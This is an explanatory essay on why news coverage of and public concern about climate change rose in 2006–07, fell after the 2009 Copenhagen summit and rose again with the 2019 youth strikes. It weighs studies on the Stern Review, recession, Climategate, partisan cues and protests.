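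Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, published his review on 30 October 2006. It ran to 700 pages and came to three main conclusions, which Covering Climate Now's *Money Won't Matter on a Dead Planet* (2026) recalls in an article by the journalist Fiona Harvey:

1. Doing nothing about climate change would cost more than acting.
2. Climate change was a market failure.
3. Economies could grow while cutting their emissions.

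Much of the argument was about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down future costs for each year of delay. Suppose climate change will do £1,000 of damage in 100 years. At 5%, that damage counts as less than £8 today, so it is hardly worth spending anything to prevent it. At 1%, it counts as about £370. Stern used a low rate because he thought future people matter as much as we do. Many economists were furious, including William Nordhaus of Yale, whose work had set the previous standard in climate economics. Harvey, who covered the dispute for the *Financial Times*, remembers "spluttering outrage".

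The Stern Review was unusually good material for journalists because it had a named author, a government behind it and a simple conclusion about money, and because experts disagreed about it. It also gave business and political reporters a reason to write about climate change, which they had mostly left to science correspondents.

The IPCC report had much more scientific authority but less of this appeal. Its first part, published in February 2007, put the probability that humans had caused most of the recent warming above 90%. Saunders and colleagues doubt that the report explains the peaks in 2007, because they do not neatly match its release dates. They also cite Mike Hulme, who found only 55 articles in ten British newspapers about the report's release and content.

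This is slightly overstated. The April peak fell in the same month as the second part of the IPCC report, and the November peak in the same month as the final summary, which Saunders and colleagues leave off their list of dates. But the July peak matches no IPCC release, and the first and third parts produced no worldwide peak. The report helped keep climate change in the news in 2007, but its release doesn't explain why coverage was already so high.

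### A rise in 27 countries

If the surge had been mainly an American reaction to Hurricane Katrina and Al Gore's film, coverage should have risen most in the United States. We can check this with data from Schäfer and colleagues, who collected 153,261 articles that mentioned climate change between 1996 and 2010 from leading newspapers in 27 countries and calculated their share of all articles in those newspapers.

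The share rose in every country. In most, it rose in late 2006 or early 2007 and stayed clearly higher until the end of 2009. The table gives a selection, with multiples calculated from the shares.

| Country | Share of articles, 2001–2005 | Share of articles, 2006–2009 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 0.30% | 2.76% | 9.2 |
| Australia | 0.52% | 3.61% | 6.9 |
| India | 0.12% | 0.58% | 4.8 |
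| All 27 countries | 0.29% | 1.26% | 4.3 |
| Germany | 0.23% | 0.90% | 3.9 |
| United States | 0.42% | 1.37% | 3.3 |
| Great Britain | 0.73% | 1.91% | 2.6 |
| Russia | 0.39% | 0.54% | 1.4 |

The American share more than tripled, while the average for all the countries more than quadrupled. The United States and Britain started from a higher level, which makes a large multiple harder to reach. The later period also includes the Copenhagen summit, so the surge of 2006 and 2007 accounts for only part of the increase. Still, a cause confined to one country is unlikely to have raised coverage in Thailand, Mexico and South Africa as well.

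Worldwide causes therefore explain the timing of the rise better than national ones, which do more to explain its size. In Australia, where energy companies and environmental groups had been fighting over emissions policy for years, climate change was a major topic before the 2007 election. In Indonesia, which hosted the Bali summit, coverage during the conference was 3.2 times the level of the surrounding months, compared with an average of 1.4 times elsewhere. The share of coverage devoted to climate change was also higher in countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, but not in those that had suffered most from extreme weather.

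Editors read each other's newspapers and use the same news agencies, so coverage could have risen in many papers at once without each editor reacting separately to the same events. If a few leading papers decided that climate change was a big story, others may have followed, much as Mazur suspected had happened in the United States around 1990. Nobody has tested this for 2006.

### Which events raised coverage?

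*What drives media attention for climate change?* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2013), by the same team, looks more closely at Australia, Germany and India. An earlier version, from 2012, gives detailed results. For each country, Schäfer and colleagues estimated how the monthly share of climate articles in two newspapers changed with summits, reports, films, extreme weather, parliamentary activity and environmental groups' press releases, holding the other factors constant in each case.

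The results are standardised, so a score of 0.3 means that when a factor rises by one standard deviation (a typical amount for that factor), the change in coverage goes up by 0.3 of its own standard deviation. UN climate summits scored 0.28 in Australia, 0.32 in Germany and 0.22 in India. Press releases from international environmental groups had similar scores, although such groups may issue more of them when journalists are already interested. The Stern Review had a detectable effect only in Australia (0.16), and IPCC reports only in Germany (0.18), a month after publication. "Cultural events" also had an effect only in Australia (0.18), but this category combined *An Inconvenient Truth* with two other films and the Live Earth concerts, so its score is weak evidence about Gore's film in particular.

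Extreme weather did not detectably affect coverage in Australia or India, but it did in Germany, probably because of a single disaster, the 2002 Elbe flood. *Climate Change Coverage*, the researchers' article for general readers at the European Journalism Observatory, concludes that politics drives coverage more than weather or new research does.

British newspapers fit this pattern less well. Saunders and colleagues counted 6,884 articles with "climate change" in the headline in *The Guardian*, *The Times*, *The Telegraph* and *The Daily Mail*. They took their list of weather and political events from sources other than the newspapers, so that it would not be limited to events journalists had chosen to cover. They analysed 1997–2004, 2005–2009 and 2010–2017 separately.

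From 2005 to 2009, extreme weather events around the world were the only events associated with more coverage. The effect was small, about 0.04 percentage points, compared with an average share of climate articles of 0.25% over the whole 21 years. International policy events had no significant effect from 2005 to 2009, but each one added 0.58 percentage points from 2010 to 2017. Coverage in *The Guardian* responded more strongly than coverage in the other three papers to weather in both periods, and to policy events in the second.

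It would be odd if summits mattered to newspapers in Germany and India but not in Britain. An effect in Britain may have been hard to detect, partly because the middle period has only 60 months and coverage in 2007 was high even in months without a summit. The weather result also needs caution, because British journalists rarely linked the weather to climate change in print. Of 1,200 headline stories about flooding in eight newspapers between 2001 and 2007, only 55 mentioned climate change. Saunders and colleagues suggest that strange weather can make an editor think of climate change even when the article doesn't mention the weather.

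### Opinion moved less than coverage

Americans grew more worried about global warming during these years, but about two-thirds of the increase came before the film reached cinemas. In Gallup's March polls, the share who worried "a great deal" rose from 26% in 2004 to 36% in 2006, about two months before the film's release, and then to 41% in 2007. Hurricane Katrina and the growing news coverage in 2005 are more likely causes of the earlier increase.

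The 41% figure was only one point above the 40% Gallup had recorded in 2000, when American newspapers gave climate change less than a quarter of the space they gave it after 2006. The rise from 2004 to 2007 looks partly like a recovery from a slump.

Global warming scored lower still as a political priority. In January 2007, after the Stern Review and before the first part of the IPCC report, the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate 23 issues for the president and Congress. Only 38% called global warming a top priority, though they could say the same of as many issues as they liked. It placed fourth from the bottom.

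This evidence only partly supports the view that concern follows the quantity of coverage. Both rose, but climate change's share of articles in leading American newspapers more than tripled, while worry rose by a little over half from its low point and the issue stayed near the bottom of the list of priorities.

### One cause or several?

No single event fits all the evidence. *An Inconvenient Truth* came out at about the right time, but its measured effects were small and brief. Hurricane Katrina came early and mainly affected the United States, and the IPCC report came late. The Stern Review matches the timing best, but researchers found an effect in only one of the three countries where they looked for one.

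Schäfer and colleagues checked whether any event had a lasting influence on coverage, and found none whose effect went beyond the following month. An effect that short produces a spike, so none of these events alone explains why coverage rose to a higher level in 2007 and stayed there.

Several causes that reinforced each other could have produced the surge in two ways. The events could have come so close together that coverage had no time to fall, and newsrooms and governments could have changed so that each new event got more attention than it would have before. Editors assigned more reporters to the subject, ministries not responsible for the environment took it up, and parliaments started drafting laws, among them Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008. Some of the events resulted from earlier attention. The British government commissioned the Stern Review in July 2005, the month of the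 Gleneagles summit. But the IPCC sets its timetable years in advance and would have reported in 2007 anyway.

Both probably happened, though the second better explains why coverage was still high in 2008, after the run of big events had ended. Researchers could test the second explanation by comparing coverage of similar events before and after the jump. If newsrooms had changed, the IPCC's major report in 2007 should have received far more coverage per newspaper than its 2001 report, and coverage should also have risen in months without major events. The film's effect would be easier to isolate, because the film opened in the United States in June 2006 and in many other countries only that autumn. If it drove the increase, coverage should have risen in each country after the film opened there, and many of the additional articles should mention Gore.

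## Why did attention and concern fall after the Copenhagen summit?

Governments had made the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, the fifteenth COP, their deadline for agreeing on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol. More than a hundred national leaders attended. Campaigners had hoped for a binding treaty, but the summit produced the Copenhagen Accord, a short statement without legal force that a small group of leaders put together in the final hours. Press attention soon dropped, and in March 2011 the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell to 25%, the lowest figure Gallup recorded between 2009 and 2016.

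In the United States, both coverage and concern had started to fall well before the summit began, so its failure cannot have started the decline.

### What fell, and when

American coverage of climate change peaked in 2007. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 2009 North American newspapers were running only about a third as many stories as in 2007, and the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC about a fifth as many. Both briefly increased their coverage for Copenhagen. These are raw counts, so shrinking newspapers may explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because newspapers did not shrink by two-thirds in two years.

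Elsewhere, coverage held up for longer, staying well above its earlier level until the end of 2009 in most of the 27 countries that Schäfer and colleagues studied. The summit also concentrated coverage in a few weeks. In *Media Coverage of Climate Change*, Barkemeyer, Figge and colleagues (2017) measured how much coverage varied from month to month in each of 113 newspapers from 41 countries. The average standard deviation was 16.1 in 2007, 10.1 in 2008 and 19.6 in 2009. Copenhagen therefore briefly interrupted a decline in American newspapers' coverage, but in much of the world it came at the end of three years of heavy coverage.

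The opinion figures in the table come from Gallup and from two surveys by Leiserowitz and colleagues, with a later survey for comparison. The two Leiserowitz surveys covered 2,164 American adults in October and November 2008 and 1,001 between December 24, 2009, and early January 2010.

| Date | Event | Opinion in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | | 41% worry a great deal |
| Autumn 2008 | Financial crisis; Barack Obama wins the presidency | 71% say global warming is happening |
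| Spring 2009 | Unemployment rising fast | More people say the news exaggerates global warming |
| June 2009 | House of Representatives passes a climate bill | |
| November 2009 | Hacked "Climategate" emails appear online | |
| December 2009 | Copenhagen summit | |
| Turn of 2010 | Unemployment about 10% | 57% say global warming is happening |
| March 2010 | | 50% blame human activity, Gallup's lowest figure |
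| July 2010 | Senate leaders give up on the climate bill | |
| March 2011 | | 25% worry a great deal, Gallup's lowest figure for 2009 to 2016 |
| May 2011 | Unemployment 9% | 64% say global warming is happening |

The most surprising change is in the share of adults who thought global warming was happening, which fell from 71% to 57% in little more than a year. That drop amounts to over 30 million adults. The share who said it was not happening doubled from 10% to 20%, and the share who thought human activities were the main cause fell from 57% to 47%. People also became less worried, with the share who were somewhat or very worried falling from 63% to 50%.

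Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that people will get bored with a problem or discouraged by the cost of solving it, but not that they will decide it doesn't exist, as some did after the Copenhagen summit.

Leiserowitz and colleagues point out that both Gallup and the Pew Research Center had found falling belief or rising doubt months before December 2009. The emails and the summit may have worsened the decline, but they cannot have started it.

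### The recession

Unemployment in the United States rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10% at the end of 2009. For the first time in 25 years of polling, Americans told Gallup that they put economic growth ahead of protecting the environment (Aton 2020, *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*).

People who are afraid of losing their jobs may have less worry to spare for the climate (the "finite pool of worry"). In January 2010, 28% of Americans told Pew that global warming should be a top priority for the president and Congress, down ten points from 2007. Energy, illegal immigration and crime had also become less of a priority, which supports this explanation, because the hacking of climate scientists' emails would not account for those declines.

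That comparison uses national averages, which many things could have changed at once. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, compared American states instead. If the recession was reducing concern, they reasoned, concern should have fallen most where unemployment rose most. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national opinion surveys, they were also less likely to say that global warming was happening or to support policies against it.

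The search result is weaker than it looks, because when thousands of people in Michigan start looking for jobs online, the share of searches that are for "global warming" falls even if the number of those searches stays the same. The survey result does not have this problem, but states that lost many jobs may have differed in other ways that affected opinion, such as their dependence on heavy industry.

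In 2012, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal made the strongest case that the recession caused the decline. They looked at more than thirty years of American polls on the environment, and at European polls from the years around the crisis. Support for environmental protection had also weakened in earlier downturns, and they thought the decline after 2008 was too sudden for gradual changes in party politics or the media to explain. The European polls mattered because the recession hit many countries that had no equivalent of the Republican Party's turn against climate policy. But their evidence is correlational. Only a few recessions have occurred since polling on the environment began, and each coincided with other changes that could have affected opinion.

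Scruggs and Benegal also predicted that concern would recover once the job market did, and not before. The record since then fits this prediction poorly. Belief that global warming was happening had recovered half of its losses by May 2011, when unemployment was still 9%. Worry, however, lagged behind the job market. Unemployment halved between late 2009 and late 2015, but Gallup usually found that 30% to 35% of Americans worried a great deal in those years, and the figure did not pass 40% until 2017.

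### Following the same people through the recession

The best test so far is a 2017 study by Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz in *Environmental Politics*. They used a survey that questioned the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011, so they could see whose minds had changed. They also had data on how badly each person felt the recession had hurt them, to which they added figures on local employment and house prices.

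*Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, NCEL's summary for American state legislators, reports that researchers found no association between local economic decline and people's beliefs about climate change or support for climate policy. This is evidence against hardship as the cause of falling concern, because those who suffered most should then have changed their views most. Changes in belief were associated with changes in the voting record of the person's own member of Congress. Where the representative had started to vote against environmental bills more often, constituents tended to lose belief or interest.

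A panel is much better evidence than two separate surveys, because the change can't be the result of the pollster reaching different people. But only about half of the people who completed the 2008 survey took part again in 2011, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who dropped out. The result held up when the researchers checked for this.

The more important limitation is that Mildenberger and Leiserowitz compared people whom the recession hurt badly with people whom it hurt less. That comparison could not detect a shift in views that was the same size in both groups. The recession was in the news every night, and even someone in Texas with a secure job might have thought that this was no time for expensive climate policy. (Jacobsen's study of Al Gore's film likewise could not detect effects of publicity that reached the whole country.) So the panel is good evidence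 against the idea that personal hardship changed people's minds, but much weaker evidence against an effect of the national mood.

*Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a review that supports the economic explanation, is consistent with this reading. It argues that concern about climate change has followed the business cycle, and that a person's own income or job has less effect.

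The pandemic recession was another test of this. In April 2020, Aton asked researchers from both sides what would happen. Leiserowitz expected people's views to stay steady while their attention turned to the economy. Matthew Kahn thought support for costly policies might fall in the short run, but he did not expect people to become climate deniers. American unemployment that month was the highest since the 1930s. Yet in March 2021, Gallup found that at least 40% of Americans still worried a great deal about climate change, far more than in 2011.

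Leiserowitz was right in this case. The two recessions were very different, since the later one was short and the government sent most households money. Still, a deep national recession does not always reduce worry about climate change.

### Unemployment and newspaper coverage

The recession could also have affected what newspapers printed. Barkemeyer and colleagues tested this in a study of about 2.6 million newspaper articles from 41 countries in 2008. They chose that year because it had no major climate summit like Copenhagen and no major IPCC report to distort the comparison. For each newspaper, they calculated the average number of climate articles per issue, which ranged from 3.9 in Australia to 0.04 in Russia. They then looked for national characteristics associated with more or less coverage, adjusting for newspaper size.

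The study measured unemployment as each country's rate minus its average over the previous ten years. Newspapers published less about climate change where unemployment was high by this measure. The estimate implies that one extra percentage point of unemployment went with roughly 16% fewer climate articles per issue.

This effect is large only when the analysis includes all the other factors and adjusts for the newspaper's language. Without the language adjustment, it is smaller and could easily be due to chance. It disappears when unemployment is tested without the other national factors. A country's quality of regulation predicted coverage much more reliably.

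The study also compares countries in a single year, whereas the question here is why coverage changed over time. That year, 2008, was early in the downturn. Unemployment rose most in India, to 1.84 points above the ten-year average, so these data cannot show what happened to newspaper coverage in a country where unemployment doubled. Barkemeyer and colleagues did get similar results when they repeated the analysis for 2007 and 2009.

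The University of Hamburg figures show that climate coverage also dropped in Germany after 2009, even though German unemployment barely rose that year and was falling again in 2010. Unemployment can hardly be the main reason for the drop there.

### The hacked emails

In November 2009, less than three weeks before the summit, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in Britain and posted online more than a thousand emails and other documents from its Climatic Research Unit, one of the main centres for the study of past temperatures. In one email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was describing how to present tree-ring data that showed falling temperatures in recent decades, when thermometers showed them rising. Critics presented the phrase as a confession that the warming was fake, and the affair became known as Climategate.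 Official investigations later cleared the scientists of misconduct. Soon after the leak, the IPCC also had to admit that its 2007 report had greatly exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt.

Leiserowitz and colleagues added questions about the emails to the survey they ran around the start of 2010. Only 29% of Americans had heard of the story, and about 25% had followed it at least a little. Of those who followed it, 47% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 11% said it had made them more certain that it was happening, and 41% said it had made no difference. Just over half said they now trusted climate scientists less.

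Only a quarter of the population followed the story, which limits how much the emails could have changed public opinion. The 47% amounts to about 12% of all adults. Even if all of them had believed in global warming before the scandal and stopped because of it, they would not account for the full 14-point drop in belief, some of which happened before anyone had seen the emails. Many of them were probably doubters already. Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they had lost trust in scientists, compared with 9% of liberals. The strongest predictor of losing trust was an individualistic outlook, which includes a dislike of government interference.

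Climategate is a better explanation for the loss of trust. The share of Americans who trusted scientists on global warming fell by nine points between the two surveys, which is compatible with the finding that about 13% of adults said the emails had reduced their trust. Scientists were still the most trusted source on the subject, at 74%, compared with 47% for Al Gore and 36% for the mainstream media.

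This study's main weakness is that it relies on people to explain their own opinions. A conservative who had distrusted climate scientists for years might well tell an interviewer that the emails were the reason. To measure the effect properly, the researchers would have needed to interview the same people just before and just after the story broke.

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith measured public interest through Google searches from 2004 to 2013 rather than self-reports. Kelly (2014) reports in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affair, which came out at about the same time, faded at the same rate, though far more people had looked it up.

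Anderegg and Goldsmith also tracked searches for "global warming hoax" as a sign of scepticism. These searches were more common in Republican states. There were fewer of them in the year after Climategate than in the year before it. If the scandal had caused a lasting increase in doubt, they should have stayed high during 2010.

This is decent evidence that people soon stopped looking the story up, but much weaker evidence of what they concluded. Someone could read about the emails once, decide that scientists were liars and never search for the subject again. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* adds that people who search for a supposed hoax may only want to know the context, and that the researchers did not claim to have measured opinion.

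Anderegg and Goldsmith's broader finding, that public interest in climate change had been declining since 2007, is more doubtful. Nghiem, Papworth and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of the Capacity of Google Trends to Measure Interest in Conservation*, used searches from the same ten years and found no decline in interest in climate change. Their results changed with the search term they chose as a benchmark. *Talking about Climate Change and Global Warming* found that searches for "global warming" fell from 2008, while searches for "climate change" rose until 2010 before falling. So a real decline in interest after Copenhagen is plausible, but between 2008 and 2010 some people may have switched terms.

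British evidence also suggests that Climategate had a modest effect. It was a domestic scandal in Britain, so if it did great damage anywhere, it should have done so there. Hulme (2013), in *Extract from Chapter 50 Climategate*, doubts that the emails can explain all the changes in British opinion, because the economy was also a factor and the public had lost trust in many other professions and institutions too. YouGov's *Talking trust climate science* (2013) reports that in 2012 and 2013 Britons still trusted senior climate academics and other scientists more than any other group to tell the truth about climate change.

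### What Republican politicians said

Few people can check climate science for themselves, so many rely on signals from politicians they already support. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes relying on them as a way to save effort, and warns that voters may follow their party with little regard for whether its evidence is accurate.

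Republican cues to voters about climate change shifted quickly in these years. In 2008 the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, had his own climate policies, and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in an advertisement calling for action. A year later, Republican politicians were citing Climategate as proof of a hoax, and Gingrich soon came close to apologising for the advertisement. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma wanted the Justice Department to open criminal investigations into 17 climate scientists. On the radio, Rush Limbaugh ridiculed Kahn and Kotchen's research, arguing that Americans had turned against climate policy simply because man-made warming was a hoax.

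Partisan messaging fits the timing of the fall in belief better than the emails do, and it would explain why conservatives reacted so differently from liberals. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz's panel provides some direct evidence, since people's views moved in the same direction as their representative's votes. But few voters follow how their representative votes on environmental bills, so the votes are probably a proxy for everything else people were hearing from their party and from conservative media.

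Voters could also have influenced politicians. Republicans took dozens of seats from Democrats in the November 2010 election, and districts already turning against climate policy were the most likely to change hands. The voting records of those districts' representatives would then have changed because public opinion had, and the panel would show the same pattern.

Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined many polls into a quarterly index of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They tested how far concern followed extreme weather, new scientific information, media coverage, politicians' statements and votes, and campaigning by advocacy groups, while allowing for the state of the economy. Politicians and the economy had the largest effects. Concern was higher when Democrats made statements in favour of action and lower when Republicans voted against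 environmental bills. Extreme weather had no detectable effect. Media coverage did affect concern, but coverage itself depended largely on politics and the economy.

People usually cite this study as evidence for elite cues, but it also supports the recession explanation. Barkemeyer and colleagues, for instance, cite it for its finding that unemployment lowers concern. The study's main weakness is that it has little data for separating so many overlapping influences. It covers only nine years, or 36 quarters, and one severe recession.

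Carmichael and Brulle returned to the subject in 2017 with data up to 2013. This time they used path analysis, which estimates a chain of effects instead of treating each cause separately. Politicians can change opinion directly, or indirectly by giving reporters something to write about. Carmichael and Brulle found that media coverage was an important link in this chain. However, the method requires researchers to decide beforehand which way the influence runs. If editors increase coverage because their readers are worried, a model that assumes coverage causes the worry will overestimate the media's effect.

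### Disappointment and the failed climate bill

The climate bill that passed the House in June 2009 would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit. Companies can buy and sell the permits, so those that can cut their emissions cheaply have a reason to do so. Opponents' main argument, that the bill would raise energy prices, was effective in a recession. The Senate never voted on the bill.

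Disappointment at the failure of the summit, and then of the bill, is a plausible cause, but researchers do not seem to have measured its effect separately. The indirect evidence mostly counts against it as an explanation for the change in public opinion. Belief was already falling before either failure. Disappointment should also have been greatest among people who wanted a treaty, who were mostly liberals, but trust in scientists fell most among conservatives.

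Hope may have reduced worry more than disappointment did. The share of Americans who thought the environment was improving rose from 26% in 2008 to 41% after Obama took office, almost entirely because Democrats and independents changed their minds. Leiserowitz and colleagues suggest that some of these people worried less about climate change because they thought the government was finally dealing with it. As the researchers acknowledge, this can't explain why anyone would stop believing that the climate was warming.

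The two failures matter more for news coverage. A treaty deadline and a Senate bill give reporters a decision to wait for, with winners and losers, and by the end of 2010 American reporters had neither. Earlier peaks in coverage had ended in much the same way, and Schäfer and colleagues found that even large events stopped affecting coverage within about a month. Coverage would probably have dropped in early 2010 even if Copenhagen had produced a treaty, though ratifying it would have brought more news later.

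### Why the causes are hard to separate

A hypothetical machinist in Ohio tells a pollster in October 2008 that global warming is happening. Over the next year, his factory cuts his hours, the Republicans he votes for start calling climate policy a job killer, and a radio host tells him about the Climategate emails. He sees on television that world leaders have argued in Copenhagen and gone home. Just after Christmas 2009, when there is snow on his drive, another pollster calls, and the machinist says he no longer believes that global warming is happening.

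Tom may not know what changed his mind. To find out, researchers would have to compare him with people who had only some of these experiences, but in 2009 nearly everyone in the country had most of them at once.

The weather is a smaller example of the same problem. *Global Warming and Expressed Belief* (Moynihan, Langer and Craighill, 2010) lists a relatively cool 2008 among the explanations proposed at the time, along with "apocalypse fatigue", in which alarming messages drive moderates away. According to Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*, Jon Krosnick, a Stanford pollster who thought a sharp Climategate effect very unlikely, also pointed to cooler weather. The second survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues followed an unusually cold and snowy December. But November 2009 had been the third warmest on record in the United States, and other pollsters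 had found the decline by then.

The causes also affected each other. The recession strengthened the argument that cap and trade would cost too much, which gave Republicans a reason to use it. Climategate gave them another argument. Researchers who hold politicians' statements constant to isolate the effect of the recession will underestimate it, because they exclude any effect the recession had through those statements. But if they leave the statements out of the analysis, they may attribute to the recession what politicians did on their own.

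Comparing countries could help, since the recession was international but the Republican Party's change of position was specific to the United States. A good test would follow the same people in several countries from 2008 to 2011. If belief fell just as far in countries where unemployment soared but the main parties still agreed on the science, the recession would be the better explanation. If it fell only in countries where a major party had changed its position, elite cues would be the better explanation.

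### Different declines, different causes

The best explanation for the fall in coverage is that the run of major political decisions ended. This fits both Germany and the United States, as well as what happened after earlier peaks. The recession probably helped to reduce climate coverage in American newspapers before the summit, but the 41-country result is too fragile to be strong evidence.

The recession helps explain why climate change fell as a priority, because several unrelated issues lost priority at the same time. Its effect on worry is less clear. The national studies found that the economy had an effect, but worry stayed low long after the job market improved, and later held up through the 2020 recession. A bad economy seems to lower worry mainly when politicians also say that the problem is exaggerated or too expensive to fix.

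Cues from political elites are the most likely main cause of the fall in belief among Americans. Personal hardship did not predict who stopped believing. The emails came too late and reached too few people to explain most of the fall, although they did give conservatives a reason to distrust scientists. The evidence for elite cues is not conclusive, because the link between belief and representatives' votes could partly reflect voters choosing politicians who already agreed with them.

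## What did the youth strikes of 2019 change?

By March 2017, well before the first school strike, American worry about global warming had more than recovered from its 2011 low. That month 45% of adults told Gallup they worried a great deal, four points more than in 2007. The previous two winters had been unusually warm in the United States. Donald Trump, who had called global warming a hoax, had also just become president, which may have alarmed people who disagreed with him. News coverage took longer to recover.

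### Paris and the 1.5°C report

In December 2015, nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, promising to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Sisco, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *Global climate marches sharply raise attention to climate change*, tracked Google searches in 46 countries and found that searches about climate change clearly rose during the Paris summit, but the rise faded within days. In the American and German outlets that the University of Hamburg studied, the share of articles about climate change stayed low until 2017.

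The agreement did give campaigners a written promise to hold governments to. Governments at the summit also asked the IPCC to report on what a limit of 1.5°C would involve. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to meet that limit, which headline writers turned into a 12-year deadline.

Earlier IPCC reports had done little to increase coverage, and it is hard to tell whether this one did more. The share of climate articles rose in 2018, but northern Europe also had a severe drought and heatwave that summer. The report was more clearly useful to campaigners. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg submitted it in place of written testimony when she appeared before the US Congress in September 2019.

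### From one pupil to millions

Thunberg was 15 when she sat down outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018 instead of going to school. She planned to stay until the general election three weeks later. After the election she went back every Friday to demand that Sweden bring its policies into line with the Paris Agreement. Pupils in other countries copied her, and the movement became known as Fridays for Future.

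The youth strike movement grew very quickly. By late January 2019, about 50,000 people had protested in some 50 places in Germany. The first global strike, on 15 March, drew an estimated 1.5 million pupils according to *From Sweden to India, school climate strikes have gone global* (Fleming, 2019), and more than 1.6 million participants according to *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba et al., 2019). Hundreds of thousands walked out again in May, in 1,664 cities according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The organisers reported 7 million participants for the week that began on 20 September (*7 million people demand action after week of climate strikes*, 2019).

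Organisers have a reason to count generously, but even if their count was twice the true figure, the September strikes were more than four times the size of the marches before the Paris summit. The campaign group 350.org's *Global Climate March* page lists 785,000 people for those marches.

Members of Extinction Rebellion, a group founded in Britain in 2018, instead broke the law without violence and expected the police to arrest them. In April 2019 they blocked Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other sites in central London for more than a week, and the police made over 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, a phrase the group had promoted.

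The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology reported that Google searches for "climate action" and "climate emergency" rose 20-fold in 2019, with spikes during the school strikes and the London blockades. The increase is less impressive than it sounds, because few people had used the phrase "climate emergency" before. Some searchers may only have wanted to know what it meant.

### Searches in 46 countries

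Sisco and colleagues avoided this problem by counting searches in ten languages for "climate change" and "global warming", terms people had been looking up for years. They measured each country's weekly searches from 2015 to 2019, then estimated how much searches rose in the weeks of the March and September strikes, allowing for the season, the long-term trend, unusual temperatures and UN summits.

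On average, the strikes raised weekly searches by 0.27 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a country's typical variation. That was 61% of the effect of the Paris summit and about 27 times the effect of a temperature one degree above normal, though one degree is hardly noticeable. If the effect of heat grows in proportion to the number of degrees above normal, a day ten degrees hotter than usual would raise that week's searches by a bit more than a third as much as a strike did.

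Searches returned to their earlier level five days after the March strike and seven days after the last day of the September strikes. Sisco and colleagues measured this only in countries where searches peaked around the strike, so the effect was probably weaker elsewhere.

Only nine of the 46 countries had such a peak in March, including Germany, France and Australia but not the United States or Britain. A country could be left out because something else caused a bigger peak in the same months, as Extinction Rebellion's blockades may have done in Britain. The number rose to 25 in September. In the other 21 countries, the September strikes, though the largest climate protest in history, were not the main reason people looked up the climate that autumn.

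The study's main weakness is that other news in the same week may have affected searches. In its results, the 2016 UN summit in Marrakech, a fairly technical meeting, appears to have raised searches almost as much as Paris did, but Trump's election victory on the summit's second day is a likelier cause. The September strikes have the same problem. World leaders met in New York on 23 September for a special UN climate summit, where Thunberg gave her "How dare you" speech. More than 250 news organisations had agreed to step up their climate coverage in the week before the summit, as part of a campaign by Covering Climate Now. Some of this resulted from the earlier strikes, since Thunberg would not otherwise have been on the stage, but the September estimate includes the effects of much more than the marches.

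Sisco and colleagues also had data on news coverage for six countries. When they held coverage constant, the estimated effect of the strikes fell by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. Many of the people who searched had therefore probably seen the strikes in the news. The data don't show who they were, and most may have already cared about the climate.

### Concern in Germany

Searches reflect brief attention and don't show whether protests change what people think. Brehm and Gruhl (2024) tested this in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, using a large German household survey with interviews throughout the year.

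Suppose a survey interviews thousands of people before the strike of 15 March 2019 and thousands after it, on dates chosen without regard to the strike. The two groups should be alike except that the second has lived through the strike. Brehm and Gruhl made this comparison for 17 protests between 2016 and 2020 that had appeared on the main evening television news, using 24,535 interviews from the two weeks before and after.

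The share of people who were at all concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, or roughly 800,000 adults in a country of Germany's size. That is a fair-sized effect for one event, given that 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015. Protests had less effect when concern was already high, presumably because the people left to persuade were the most resistant.

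School strikes raised concern by 1.0 points and confrontational protests by 1.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that blockades put people off the issue. (Most of the confrontational protests were the work of Ende Gelände, a German anti-coal group. Extinction Rebellion organised only two.)

This effect seems to last longer than the rise in searches. Concern was still higher 29 to 42 days after a protest, and the estimate was about the same when Brehm and Gruhl compared the 90 days before and after a protest. A 90-day window may also pick up some of the general rise in concern during those years. The two results are compatible, because people can stop searching for a topic and still worry about it.

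The weak point is that organisers chose the dates of the protests, whereas the interviews were random. They held the May 2019 strike just before the European elections to influence how people voted, and the November strike just before a UN summit. Fortune (2019) reported that on 20 September demonstrators gathered a few steps from where Angela Merkel's government had been negotiating its climate package. A German interviewed the following week had heard about both the protest and the package. Brehm and Gruhl adjusted for UN summits and federal elections, but that does not remove the effects of the climate package or the European elections.

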